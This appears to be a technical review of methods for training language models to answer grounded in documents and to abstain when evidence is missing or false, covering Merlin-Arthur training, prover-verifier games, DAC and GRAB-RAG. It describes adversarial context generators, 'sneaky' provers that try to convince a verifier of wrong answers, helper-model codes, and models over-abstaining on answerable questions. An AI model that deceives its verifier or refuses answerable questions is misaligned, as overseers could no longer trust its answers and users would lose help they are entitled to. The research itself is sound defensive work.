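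A different test would meet the requirement by showing Arthur the context and a proposed answer that is right in half of the cases, then asking whether the answer is right. The guarantee would then apply to Arthur as a checker of answers, which is useful but isn't what the paper measured. Another option is to prove the theorem for more than two classes, which Wäldchen and colleagues leave to future work. That could give larger numbers, since a name drawn from 1,024 equally likely ones carries 10 bits of information.

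Without such a repair, completeness and soundness are still useful measurements for free-text answers, and the score is a reasonable way to combine them into one number, but it is no longer a proven minimum.

### The question can carry the information

In Wäldchen and colleagues' game, Arthur sees only the pixels it receives, but in the document version it also always sees the question and may remember the answer from pre-training. An Arthur that has memorised every answer and ignores the context would answer correctly on both Merlin's text and Morgana's. Under the paper's looser definition of soundness, both measures would then be 100%, and the formula would certify 1 bit.

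The theorem still holds here. If the question counts as part of what Merlin sends, the text Arthur receives does determine the answer. But the question alone would have been enough, so the score can't establish that the information came from the document. Testing only the questions Arthur already gets right doesn't help, because those include all the ones whose answers Arthur has memorised.

Parcalabescu's article uses a stricter definition, which accepts only abstention. Under that definition, the memorising Arthur has a soundness of 0% and a score of zero. The stricter definition is an improvement because it can only lower the score, but the scores in the January paper use the looser one.

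### An average over a test set

Completeness and soundness are rates over many questions, and Pr is an average over many selections, so the score does not apply to a single answer. Parcalabescu's article wrongly says that it "applies to a single answer after the fact", and for that reason recommends it to people who have to justify a decision to an auditor or a court.

Wäldchen and colleagues do derive a statement about individual selections from this average. If the average precision is Pr, then for any δ, at least a share 1 − (1 − Pr)/δ of the selections have a precision of 1 − δ or more. For the worked example with Pr = 0.8:

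- At least half of the selections have a precision of 0.6 or more (δ = 0.4).
- At least a fifth have a precision of 0.75 or more (δ = 0.25).

This doesn't identify which selections those are. The reply to the buyer with the late notice might rest on one of the others.

The error rates are also only estimates from a sample, the test set. Wäldchen and colleagues' formula adds a margin of √(ln 80 / 2N) to each measured rate, where N is the number of test examples, so that we can be 95% sure the true rates are no higher. With 1,000 examples the margin is 4.7 percentage points, which lowers the guarantee in the worked example from 0.28 to 0.13 bits. With 10,000 examples the margin is 1.5 points, which lowers it to 0.22 bits.

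The formula also has a term for the difference between the test data and the data the system handles in use. Nobody knows how large this term is for a model tested on Wikipedia questions and then used on supplier contracts, so a company would have to measure completeness and soundness on its own documents.

### The printed scores don't match the printed error rates

According to Parcalabescu's article, anyone who doubts the score can recompute it. The January paper reports conditional completeness, conditional soundness and the resulting score for three models on three datasets, so recomputing the score requires only the simplified formula. For Llama-3.2-1B on TriviaQA after ordinary fine-tuning, completeness is 99% and soundness is 91%. These values give a precision of at least 0.907 and a score of 0.55, but the paper reports a score of 0.03.

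| Model and dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning, printed | Recomputed | Merlin-Arthur, printed | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, SQuAD 2.0 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SQuAD 2.0 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B, SQuAD 2.0 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, HotpotQA | 0 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HotpotQA | 0 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
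| Llama-3.2-1B, TriviaQA | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TriviaQA | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B, TriviaQA | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The paper also reports a score of 0 for every model before training. Calculating the score from its published rates gives at most 0.03 on HotpotQA, which is consistent with 0, but 0.35 to 0.51 on SQuAD 2.0 and 0.12 to 0.68 on TriviaQA.

Rounding can't explain the large gaps. Allowing for rounding, rates of 99% and 91% would give Llama-3.2-1B a score between 0.52 and 0.58. The paper prints 0.03 for this model after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.29 after Merlin-Arthur training, even though the two rates are the same in both cases. The printed scores must therefore depend on something besides the printed percentages.

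The paper doesn't explain the difference. One possibility is that the percentages are averages over all questions, while the scores use the worse of two groups, as the theorem requires. A score of 0.03 would fit a group with 99% completeness and about 37% soundness. This would also explain why the numbers agree best on HotpotQA, the only one of the three datasets with no questions labelled unanswerable, and so no second group of that kind. This is a guess, but the promised code release could settle it.

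Merlin-Arthur training clearly raises both the printed and the recomputed scores on HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0. On TriviaQA, the printed scores rise by 0.26 to 0.38, but the recomputed scores stay level for the two Llama models and fall from 0.55 to 0.44 for Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B has the largest printed gain, 0.38, even though its soundness dropped from 92% to 85%. The article's headline claim is that the grounding score rises "by up to 0.38". That claim covers more models and datasets than the table, so the figure may come from another run. If it comes from the Qwen3-4B run on TriviaQA, the printed error rates contradict it.

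### Grounded answers can be false

Even a perfect score would not show that the answers are true, because the theorem compares Merlin's text with the label in the dataset without checking either against the facts. If a company takes its test documents and answer key from outdated contracts, an Arthur that reads them carefully can score the full bit and still give the buyer the wrong answer. Parcalabescu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn that the model will treat misinformation in its sources as proof.

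A selection can also be informative without being a reason for the answer, because Morgana can't expose a correlation that is already in the data. Wäldchen and colleagues give the example of a well-known image collection in which water is a strong sign of a boat. They prove that a selection that scores well is either informative in the real world or misrepresented in the dataset. Telling which requires someone who knows what the data should look like, such as a lawyer who can judge whether a clause bears on the deadline or merely tends to appear in the same contracts.

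## How the context generators should be updated

The Merlin-Arthur guarantee is only as strong as its adversary, and an adversary that catches the answering model's mistakes early in training may miss them later. Developers therefore have to decide whether the source of the training contexts should change as the model learns. There are five main options:

- Build the contexts once, before training, as Li and colleagues and Sato and colleagues did. These contexts stay the same whatever the model learns.
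- Rebuild the contexts at every step with a fixed rule that consults the current model. Merlin and Morgana work this way for documents, and neither has any parameters to train.
- Train the helper and the adversary as networks, or search for their best choices. Wäldchen and colleagues tried both for images.
- Train a search agent together with the answering model, and reward it for finding evidence the model can use.
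- Finish training the answering model, then use its contexts to retrain the retriever.

For the third option, Wäldchen and colleagues used U-Nets, networks that output a mask for an image in one pass, and Frank-Wolfe optimisers, which search for a good mask on each image in repeated small steps. The helper's mask should minimise the classifier's loss and the adversary's should maximise it. A U-Net takes little compute to run but has to generalise from its training images, whereas an optimiser optimises the mask for each image directly. With U-Nets, each training step updated the classifier first and then both mask networks.

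The guarantee was tightest when the helper and the adversary used the same method. With very small masks, the classifier tended to fail on one of the two classes while staying accurate on the other. In the supplier contract example, the equivalent would be a model that answers whenever the notice is late and abstains whenever it is on time. An average over all questions could hide this, so developers should measure completeness separately for each answer.

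### What to reward the adversary for

If the adversary is rewarded whenever the answering model fails to give the right answer, it can earn that reward every time by deleting the whole contract. This teaches the model little, because an empty page is easy to detect. A limit on how much text the adversary may hide, such as the 60% in Merlin-Arthur training, prevents it from deleting everything.

If the adversary earns a point only when the model gives a wrong answer, it has to leave text that could lead the model to one, such as the rule about writing. Both Wäldchen et al. and Parcalabescu et al. use this kind of objective.

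The context generator could also be trained to maximise regret, the gap between the reward a capable agent could get on a task and the reward the trained agent gets. Dennis and colleagues proposed this objective in 2020 for generating reinforcement learning tasks. For contexts, the answering model would get a reward of 1 for answering correctly from a sufficient context or abstaining on an insufficient one, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the adversary's reward under each objective.

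| Context and reply | Reward for lowering accuracy | Reward for wrong answers | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole contract deleted, model abstains | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deadline deleted, model says "yes" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deadline deleted, model abstains | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deadline present, model abstains | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Deadline present, model says "no" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Regret is the only one of the three that is high exactly when the model makes a mistake. It also covers over-abstention, which an adversary rewarded for wrong answers is not trained to find. But computing regret requires knowing whether each context is sufficient, or having a stronger model for comparison.

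Rewarding wrong answers has another drawback when training succeeds. Morgana scores each sentence by the probability of a wrong answer when that sentence is hidden. The next table uses invented probabilities to compare two sentences of the contract early and late in training.

| Hidden sentence | Stage | "No" | Abstain | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Early | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
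| Place of delivery | Early | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Deadline | Late | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Place of delivery | Late | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Early in training, Morgana's score clearly distinguishes the sentence containing the deadline. Late in training, both sentences score 0.02 because the model abstains when the deadline is hidden and answers correctly when it is visible. Morgana's choice between them is then mostly noise, even though only the deadline sentence contains the evidence.

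Ranking the sentences by the probability of the right answer would still separate them, at 0.02 versus 0.95. Parcalabescu's article describes a similar ranking, which orders the sentences by how much the right answer depends on them. Merlin and Morgana then hide text from opposite ends of the list. The paper's pseudocode instead uses the probability of a wrong answer. The paper's version should make better traps early in training, while the article's should keep removing the evidence later. A developer could switch from the paper's version to the article's once the model abstains on most of Morgana's contexts.

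### Codes between the helper and the model

A trained helper and the answering model can develop a code together, as in the example of boats and islands. A helper without parameters can't develop a code, but it can strengthen one that the model has already learned. Merlin keeps the sentences that make the right answer more likely, whether or not they contain evidence. If the model has learned to associate a certain heading with short deadlines, Merlin may keep the heading and hide the deadline, and the loss then rewards the model for answering from the heading.

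Parcalabescu and colleagues saw signs of this in the models trained with ordinary fine-tuning. These models had higher completeness on HotpotQA than those trained with Merlin-Arthur, but Merlin's contexts contained the evidence less often. Groundedness, their term for the share of contexts that still contain the evidence, is worth tracking during training because completeness can improve while the model relies on the wrong text.

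### Cycling and the order of play

When Morgana's choices become random, more of its contexts keep the deadline, and the model gets less practice at abstaining. If the model starts to guess again, the probability of wrong answers rises and Morgana can find the deadline again. Training could repeat this cycle without settling. Parcalabescu and colleagues describe their training as stable, but it lasted only about 200 steps, which may be too short for a slow cycle to appear.

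Research on prover-verifier games suggests a precaution. In these games a prover tries to convince a verifier of an answer, and the verifier has to judge whether to believe it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained language models to play with solutions to maths problems. The prompt assigns the prover a helpful or a sneaky role. If V is the verifier's score for a solution, the prover earns

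- V if it is helpful and the solution is correct, or if it is sneaky and the solution is incorrect
- −V otherwise.

A sneaky prover therefore loses reward when it convinces the verifier of a correct solution, and earns little for an unconvincing incorrect one. In each round of training, the verifier first learns from solutions by the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each. The prover then trains against the new verifier on a separate half of the problems.

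The older provers remain in the mixture, so the verifier keeps training against their tricks. The same approach could work for documents. If a developer stored some of Morgana's early contexts, the model would continue to train on cases without the deadline even after Morgana's current choices had become noise.

The order in which the players commit to strategies also matters. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* that the game has dysfunctional solutions when the prover commits first, but desirable equilibria when the verifier commits first or both choose at the same time. A likely reason is that their prover is rewarded for winning whether or not its answer is true. If it moves first, any useful information it sends helps the verifier catch its false answers, so it does better by sending none.

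Training on a fixed dataset resembles a game in which the prover moves first, because the contexts are set and the model adapts to them. Recomputing the masks is closer to a game in which the verifier moves first, because Merlin and Morgana respond to the current model. The comparison is loose, since someone building a dataset isn't trying to win, but it fits the main weakness of fixed contexts, which is that a model can learn their quirks.

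*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proves a stronger result for a version in which one model solves the problem and another, the translator, writes the proof. When the verifier leads, the players are in equilibrium if and only if the translator is faithful to the solver's answer and the verifier meets the completeness and soundness conditions. Like Morgana, the sneaky translator receives the right answer so that it can avoid it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach the equilibrium.

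Adversaries can also be trained for retrieved text. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) describes ATM, in which one language model, the attacker, fabricates documents to stop the answering model from answering correctly. The attacker's reward is based on perplexity, which is higher when the answering model assigns a text lower probability. Direct preference optimisation trains the attacker to prefer whichever of its two fabrications has the higher perplexity. After the answering model has learned the basics of answering from documents, the two models train in turn.

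Rewarding the attacker for lowering accuracy is less of a problem in ATM than it would be for Morgana, because ATM's attacker writes text instead of deleting it. But ATM trains the answering model to stay correct under attack, so it teaches the model to resist false documents more than to abstain.

### When Morgana leaves the evidence in place

If Morgana hides only one of two copies of the deadline, the context is still sufficient, and rewarding abstention on it encourages over-abstention.

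A partial remedy is to hide sentences one at a time and score the rest again after each deletion. Once one copy of the deadline is hidden, the answer depends on the other, and the new scores reflect that. Hiding three of five sentences this way takes 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 passes through the model instead of 5. The method still fails if neither copy is chosen.

The other remedy is to check whether each finished context is sufficient, however it was produced. The search method in the next part does this, and the quality of its check matters a great deal.

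### Divide and Cooperate

Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, train a search agent and an answering model together using a method called Divide and Cooperate (DAC). DAC has no adversary, and insufficient contexts arise when the search fails.

The searcher reads the question, writes a query, reads the three passages that come back, and decides whether to search again. It can search up to four times. The answering model then receives the question and the retrieved passages and replies "unknown" if it can't find the answer in them.

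Let s be 1 if the evidence is sufficient, v be 1 if the answering model abstains, and a be 1 if its answer is right. Each is otherwise 0. The rewards are

searcher: s · (1 − v)

answering model: s · a + (1 − s) · v.

| Evidence | Reply | Searcher earns | Answering model earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient | Wrong answer | 1 | 0 |
| Sufficient | Abstention | 0 | 0 |
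| Insufficient | Abstention | 0 | 1 |
| Insufficient | Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |

With these rewards, neither role is penalized for the other's mistakes. If the searcher finds the deadline clause and the answering model miscalculates, only the answering model is penalized. If the searcher misses the clause, the answering model can still earn its point by abstaining.

The factor (1 − v) also makes the searcher adapt to the answering model. Suppose two documents give the deadline, one plainly and one in dense legal language, and the model currently accepts only the plain one. The searcher then gets its point by fetching the plain document. As the model improves, the searcher can also get the point by fetching harder documents. The factor s prevents the searcher from being rewarded for fetching documents that merely persuade the model to answer.

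Park and colleagues also give the searcher feedback on each query. They run the answering model after every search and use the change in the searcher's score as the reward for that query. If the first query finds only the rule about writing and the second finds the deadline, the second query gets the point. If a third query's results then led the model to abstain, that query would lose the point.

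#### How DAC checks sufficiency

For speed, Park and colleagues check whether the retrieved documents provide sufficient evidence by searching them for the answer's exact words. They acknowledge that this check can miss paraphrased evidence and can accept documents that mention the answer by chance.

The check also counts the evidence as sufficient if the model's answer matches the reference answer. A model that answers correctly from memory therefore earns a full reward for both roles, even if the documents are irrelevant. This conflicts with Parcalabescu's strict rule, and it rewards the searcher regardless of what it finds when the model can already answer the question. A language model could judge sufficiency more accurately, but it would have to read the results of every search during training.

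#### Hard positives

The answering model's reward has no penalty for abstaining on a sufficient context, which encourages over-abstention on hard questions. Park and colleagues counter this with hard positives, which are sufficient contexts with added text that makes them harder to use. They search with the original question, take the top 15 passages, remove any that the searcher has already found, and append the three lowest-ranked remaining passages to the context. For the contract, a hard positive might contain the deadline clause followed by three clauses from agreements with other suppliers.

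DAC builds its hard positives, which mix the evidence with distractors, from whatever the current searcher finds. These contexts still contain the evidence, so only a correct answer earns the reward. Li and colleagues and Sato and colleagues also train on evidence mixed with distractors, but their contexts stay fixed.

DAC adds the extra passages only to sufficient contexts, so a model could learn to treat a few loosely related passages at the end as a sign that the answer is present. Adding the same kind of passages to some insufficient contexts would remove this clue.

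#### Accuracy with abstention disabled

Park and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and tested them on seven question sets. For the main results, they removed the instruction to reply "unknown" and made the models answer every question, so these results measure accuracy but not abstention.

The strongest earlier methods were Search-R1, which trains one model to search and answer, and DART, which uses separate parameters for reasoning and for using tools. The table gives averages over the seven sets, and each row includes the better of these two methods.

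| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B: earlier | Qwen2.5-7B: DAC | Qwen3-8B: earlier | Qwen3-8B: DAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers matching the reference exactly | 40.3% | 42.3% | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Answers judged right by a language model | 49.6% | 52.7% | 55.8% | 57.4% |
| Searches judged to have found enough evidence | 54.3% | 58.2% | 58.1% | 60.2% |

Both roles seem to contribute. When DAC's answering model used the documents Search-R1 found, it matched the reference answer on 41.0% of questions with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 39.6% for Search-R1 itself. With Qwen3-8B, the figures were 46.8% and 45.6%.

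The gains are modest, and some depend on the training set-up. DART normally starts with a round of supervised fine-tuning, which Park and colleagues left out of the main comparison. When they started both methods with supervised fine-tuning and used the same kind of added parameters for each, DAC's lead over DART on Qwen3-8B shrank from 1.6 points to 0.9.

#### Which parts of DAC matter

Park and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, using Qwen3-8B. One of the seven test sets, Bamboogle, has only 125 questions but counts as much as the others in the average, so the last column gives the average without it.

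| Change to DAC | Seven sets | Without Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher rewarded only if the final answer is right | −1.6 | −1.5 |
| Searcher rewarded only if the evidence is sufficient | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| No hard positives | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| About 100 extra steps that reward only right answers | +0.7 | +0.6 |

Hard positives matter most. Without them, the model abstained more often on sufficient evidence during training, so it got little practice at answering from hard contexts. Its accuracy fell below that of the best earlier methods, even with abstention switched off at test time.

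Either of the simpler rewards for the searcher removes DAC's lead over the earlier methods, but it is unclear which is worse. Rewarding sufficiency alone lowered the Bamboogle score by 8.8 points, but that is only 11 questions, and the ranking of the two rewards reverses when Bamboogle is left out. The training curves fit Park and colleagues' explanation. The search improved slowly when rewarded for right answers and quickly when rewarded for sufficiency, but in the second case the answering model hardly got better at using what the search found.

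They also took questions on which the answering model had abstained even though the searcher had found sufficient evidence. They gave the same, unchanged model the evidence found by later versions of the searcher. The model abstained less and answered correctly more often, so the searcher had learned to find evidence that the model could use more easily.

The extra steps in the last row improve accuracy by dropping the reward for abstaining. Developers who want the model to abstain in use should probably skip them, because models trained on answers alone stopped abstaining in experiments by Joren and colleagues and by Li and colleagues.

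The main experiments use one set of parameters for both roles. Park and colleagues also compared shared and separate parameters using low-rank adaptation. Sharing worked slightly better early in training, but separate parameters did better in the end, with 39.8% versus 38.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and 46.6% versus 45.2% for Qwen3-8B.

#### How well DAC's model abstains

To test the abstentions, Park and colleagues forced the models to answer the questions they had abstained on. Qwen3-8B got 10.9% of them right, compared with 53.8% of the questions it had chosen to answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 12.9% and 47.7%. The models therefore abstain mostly on questions they would have got wrong.

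But the models seem to abstain far too rarely. Together with the overall accuracy on each test set, these accuracies imply that both models abstained on about 17% of questions on average. The language model that judged the searches found the evidence insufficient for about 40% of questions. Even if every abstention was justified, the models answered more than half of the questions for which they lacked sufficient evidence. This estimate is rough because the overall accuracy comes from a prompt without the option to abstain, but the gap is large.

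One likely cause is the lenient sufficiency check, which rewards correct answers from memory. Another is that a better searcher leaves the model fewer insufficient contexts on which to practise abstaining. Morgana has a similar problem when its signal fades, but here the shortage arises because the searcher is cooperative. Adding a fixed share of contexts with the evidence removed would let the model keep practising however good the searcher became.

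#### The threshold model behind hard positives

Park and colleagues explain over-abstention with a simple mathematical model. Each context has a difficulty h between 0 and 1, and the answering model picks a threshold θ. It answers if h is at most θ and abstains otherwise. Training mixes insufficient contexts with weight i, ordinary sufficient contexts with weight e, and hard positives with weight n. For given weights, the best threshold is the one that maximises

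i · [1 − F(θ)] + e · C(θ) + n · D(θ).

F(θ) is the share of insufficient contexts that the model answers. C(θ) is the share of ordinary sufficient contexts that it answers correctly, and D(θ) is the same share for hard positives.

Suppose no ordinary sufficient context is harder than some level b. Raising the threshold θ above b then earns no extra reward on those contexts and loses reward on insufficient ones. Without hard positives, the best θ is therefore at most b, and the model abstains on any context harder than b, even if it could have answered correctly. If the model can answer some hard positives above b, a large enough n moves the best θ above b.

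They also describe a game based on this model. The answering model commits to a threshold first. A helpful searcher then offers the easiest sufficient context, with h = 0, and a sneaky searcher offers the hardest, with h = 1, to make the model abstain when it shouldn't. This sneaky searcher is the reverse of Morgana, which tries to make the model answer when it shouldn't. The insufficient contexts are spread evenly over all difficulties. If the model answers the hardest sufficient context correctly with probability c, its best threshold is

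- 0 when i is greater than n · c
- 1 when n · c is greater than i.

With c = 0.6, the hard positives need at least 1.67 times the weight of the insufficient contexts to change the outcome. In this game, they then remove over-abstention by moving the threshold to 1, where the model answers in every context, including the insufficient ones.

The game is an extreme case, but the general model has a similar limitation. Hard positives can only move the threshold, because the difficulty scores are fixed and the model can't learn to tell hard sufficient contexts from insufficient ones. A real language model can learn this, and the ablation suggests that hard positives also improve its answers. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they hold the model's answering ability fixed and prove nothing about whether training converges. They also acknowledge that a higher threshold may let in more insufficient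 contexts, so anyone who adds hard positives should check that unsupported answers don't rise as over-abstention falls.

Park and colleagues' hard positives contain only irrelevant or loosely related text. They suggest that future work could train an adversary to produce harder ones, much as the sneaky searcher does in the game. This adversary and Morgana would together cover both errors, as regret does.

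### Retraining the retriever

Parcalabescu and colleagues use the contexts from a finished answering model to improve the retriever. For the contract, the retriever should learn to rank the passage with the deadline clause above a nearly identical passage without it.

The retriever turns the question and each document into vectors and ranks the documents by similarity. For a question q, its training loss is

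−log [ Σ exp f(q, d⁺) / Σ exp f(q, d) ],

where f is the similarity divided by a constant. The upper sum covers the documents that should rank high (positives), and the lower one covers all the documents in the pool. The loss falls when the positives become more similar to the question and the others (negatives) less similar.

In the basic version, the positive is the original document. On SQuAD 2.0 and HotpotQA, the negatives include unrelated documents, related ones, and copies of the original with the answer's sentence deleted or replaced. For the Merlin-Arthur version, the researchers replace up to four negatives:

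- Two of Merlin's contexts, with 30% and 60% of the text hidden, become positives if the model answers correctly from Merlin's context.
- Two of Morgana's contexts, with 60% and 80% hidden, become negatives if the model answers wrongly or abstains.

(The paper's pseudocode requires a Morgana context to be both unsound and rejected. No context can meet both conditions, because an abstention counts as sound, so anyone reproducing the method should follow the description in the text.)

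This raised Recall@1, the share of questions for which the right document ranks first, by 2 to 11 percentage points across the three datasets. On SQuAD 2.0, contexts from both Merlin and Morgana worked better than contexts from only one of them.

The size of the gain may not carry over to a working system. The original retriever was already close to the maximum score, so the researchers weakened it by resetting the last two of its 12 layers to random values. They also averaged the results over three validation sets, two of which used randomly masked documents as negatives. Those two sets resemble the Merlin-Arthur training more than ordinary retrieval does. On TriviaQA, the basic version had only random documents as negatives, so any hard negatives might have helped.

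The method can also pass the answering model's mistakes on to the retriever. If the model abstains even though Morgana left the deadline in the context, the retriever learns to rank a useful document lower. Developers would prevent this by checking the contexts for leftover evidence, which they can do offline because the answering model has finished training.

### Fixed or recomputed contexts

Parcalabescu argues that contexts should be recomputed because a dataset made in advance covers only the mistakes the model was making at that time. This is plausible, but neither the article nor the paper compares recomputed masks with fixed ones. The closest experiment is in the retriever study, where the researchers also made masks with the original model instead of the trained one. They discuss the value of using both players but not the effect of changing the model.

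Sato and colleagues show that fixed contexts can be quite effective, even when part of the evidence is present. But the Merlin-Arthur experiments used different contexts and a looser definition of success, so we can't tell from these results which approach is better.

The time needed for recomputing depends on document length. If training on three contexts per question takes three times as long as training on one, the times that Parcalabescu and colleagues report imply that choosing sentence masks adds only about 17% to 21% to the total time, while choosing token masks more than doubles it.

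These times are for SQuAD 2.0, whose contexts are single paragraphs of perhaps five sentences. A contract with forty sentences needs eight times as many passes, and each pass covers about eight times as much text. Choosing sentence masks would take roughly 64 times as long, or 3 to 9 minutes per step instead of 3 to 8 seconds, which is longer than the training itself takes. For long documents, developers could mask whole paragraphs or refresh the masks only occasionally.

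Fixed masks save computation only when training goes over the same questions several times, or when a simple program deletes marked evidence. If fixed masks come from the same procedure as updated ones and no question repeats, making them with the original model takes as many passes as making them with the current one. Two hundred steps with 128 questions each need not repeat any, since they use 25,600 questions, fewer than half the number of unanswerable ones in SQuAD 2.0.

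Researchers could run a fair test relatively easily by training three copies of a model on the same questions with the same loss. The first would use contexts with the marked evidence deleted by a program, the second would use masks from the original model, and the third would use masks from the current model. Copies that need less computation per step could train for longer, so that all three use the same total. Testing them on one shared set of contexts, including some with partial evidence, would separate the benefit of choosing deletions with a model from the benefit of updating those deletions during training.

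Without such a test, a developer whose data already marks the evidence has little reason to start with anything more complicated than fixed matched pairs. Recomputed masks make more sense for an archive with no marked evidence, because Merlin and Morgana need only questions and answers.

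## Misleading evidence and conflict with the model's memory

Morgana hides sentences but never rewrites them, and most other context generators also work by leaving evidence out. An archive can also contain false evidence, such as an outdated version of a contract. False evidence tests a model differently from missing evidence, as one edit to the supplier contract shows. In the edited example, the buyer still gave notice after fifteen working days, and the true deadline is still ten.

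| Deadline clause in the context | Best reply from the context alone | Is the reply true? |
|---|---|---|
| "Within ten working days" | "No, the notice is late." | Yes |
| Deleted | "These clauses set no deadline." | Yes |
| "Within twenty working days" | "Yes, the notice is in time." | No |

A model can detect the deletion by recognizing that it needs a deadline and finding none. This check misses the edited contract, which still contains a deadline. The edited contract reads exactly like a genuine one with a twenty-day deadline, so a model that learned to abstain on the false version would also have to abstain on the genuine one. To tell them apart, the model needs information from outside the clause, such as its memory, a second copy of the contract, or a date showing that this version has expired.

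### GRAB-RAG

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, compared missing and misleading evidence directly. The benchmark, GRAB-RAG, asks the same question with four different contexts, each of five passages:

- **Supportive:** all five passages come from the dataset's evidence for the answer. Each question has only one or two such passages, so they repeat.
- **Degraded:** three places hold the evidence, and two hold distractors, which the retriever ranked highly but which lack the answer.
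- **Missing:** all five passages are distractors.
- **Misleading:** one evidence passage has its answer changed to a wrong one of the same kind, and the other four are distractors. In one example, a passage about the singer Tami Lynn names Anne Archer instead.

The model should answer from supportive and degraded contexts and abstain on missing and misleading ones. Setiawan took 500 questions each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and a program managed to write a misleading passage for 532 of the 1,000. Three small open models (Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B) answered them without any further training, under five policies:

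- **No instruction to abstain:** the prompt only tells the model to answer from the passages.
- **Instruction:** the prompt adds that the model should abstain if the passages don't contain enough information.
- **Reasoning:** the model first reasons about whether the passages are sufficient.
- **Conflict check:** the model answers once with the passages and once from memory, and the system abstains if the two answers differ.
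- **Entailment verifier:** a second model compares each passage with the answer from memory, and the system abstains if any passage contradicts it.

The conflict check and the verifier both start with the model's responses to the plain instruction. They keep the abstentions, as well as any answer for which the model has no confident alternative in memory.

The table averages the results over the models and datasets. The over-abstention rate covers only questions that the model answered correctly from the supportive context under the plain instruction, so the rate for the plain instruction is zero by definition.

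| Policy | Answered, missing | Answered, misleading | Answered, supportive | Over-abstention, supportive | Over-abstention, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 6% | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Instruction | under 1% | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% | 8.7% |
| Reasoning | 0% | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% | 11.5% |
| Conflict check | under 1% | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% | 55.7% |
| Entailment verifier | under 1% | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% | 51.4% |

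In all 30 combinations of model, dataset and policy, the model answered more often when the passages were misleading than when the evidence was missing. The plain instruction almost eliminated answers when evidence was missing, but the models still answered between 13.6% and 74.3% of questions when the passages were misleading. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted name or date and 3% were right. Reasoning about sufficiency made little difference, as expected when the passages appear sufficient.

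Setiawan calls this a collapse of abstention, which is a little too strong. The prompt tells the models to use only the passages, and a passage that names Anne Archer as the singer does answer the question, so a model that repeats the name has followed its instructions. The experiment shows that an instruction about missing information does not protect against false information, as Setiawan also concludes.

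The models abstained on misleading passages much more often in HotpotQA (81.7%) than in Natural Questions (52.4%), probably because changing one fact in a chain can make it inconsistent with the rest. Some edits were also absurd, such as one that replaced the Dutch Empire with the Samuel Adams Brewery in a passage about a conflict with Indonesia. In a sample of 200 edits, 13% were broken in this way, but excluding them raised the average answer rate only from 33.0% to 34.1%.

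#### What the two checks recover and cost

The conflict check mostly made the system abstain more often, whether the context was supportive or misleading. Relative to the plain instruction, it kept about 42% of the answers from supportive contexts and 32% of those from misleading ones. It separated the two poorly because the models' memory was weak. Without passages, they correctly answered only 12% of the questions used in the misleading condition, and a wrong answer from memory can conflict with a true passage as easily as with a false one.

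The entailment verifier was more selective, keeping 69% of the answers from supportive contexts and 34% from misleading ones. But supportive contexts contain no distractors, and the verifier kept only 52% of the answers from degraded contexts, which do. Setiawan suspects that the entailment model mistakes some related passages for contradictions. If so, part of the verifier's success on misleading contexts may also come from rejecting answers because of the four distractors rather than the false passage. The verifier also accepts a false answer when the model's memory contains the same error.

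Setiawan measured how much harm weak memory does by giving the verifier the correct answer in place of the remembered one, using Llama on Natural Questions. Over-abstention on supportive contexts fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, and the model still answered only about 7% of misleading questions. On degraded contexts, over-abstention stayed at 58.3%. No working system has the correct answer to compare with, and Setiawan presents both checks as diagnostic tools, not as methods to deploy.

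They would be of little use for the supplier contract even with a better model. If the model has learned that most such contracts allow ten days, it will flag every genuine twenty-day clause as well as the false one.

### Earlier tests with false and distracting passages

Whether a model should resist a false passage depends on the purpose of the test. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) scored the behaviour the opposite way from Setiawan, counting an answer as correct if it followed the false passage. It used about 1,000 multiple-choice questions from school science, with passages written by a language model to support a wrong option, for example that a branch floats because wood is magnetic. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the original questions correctly without a passage, but with one it chose the option the passage supported only 47.5% of the time.

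Ming and colleagues treat that as a failure to read faithfully, whereas Setiawan's scoring would count every planted answer as a failure to abstain. Faithful reading matters when the document is the authority. For example, a lawyer wants the model to report a contract's unusual deadline even if it contradicts what the model has learned about contracts. When the document is only a source about the world, such as a web page about wood, the model needs to resist misleading claims.

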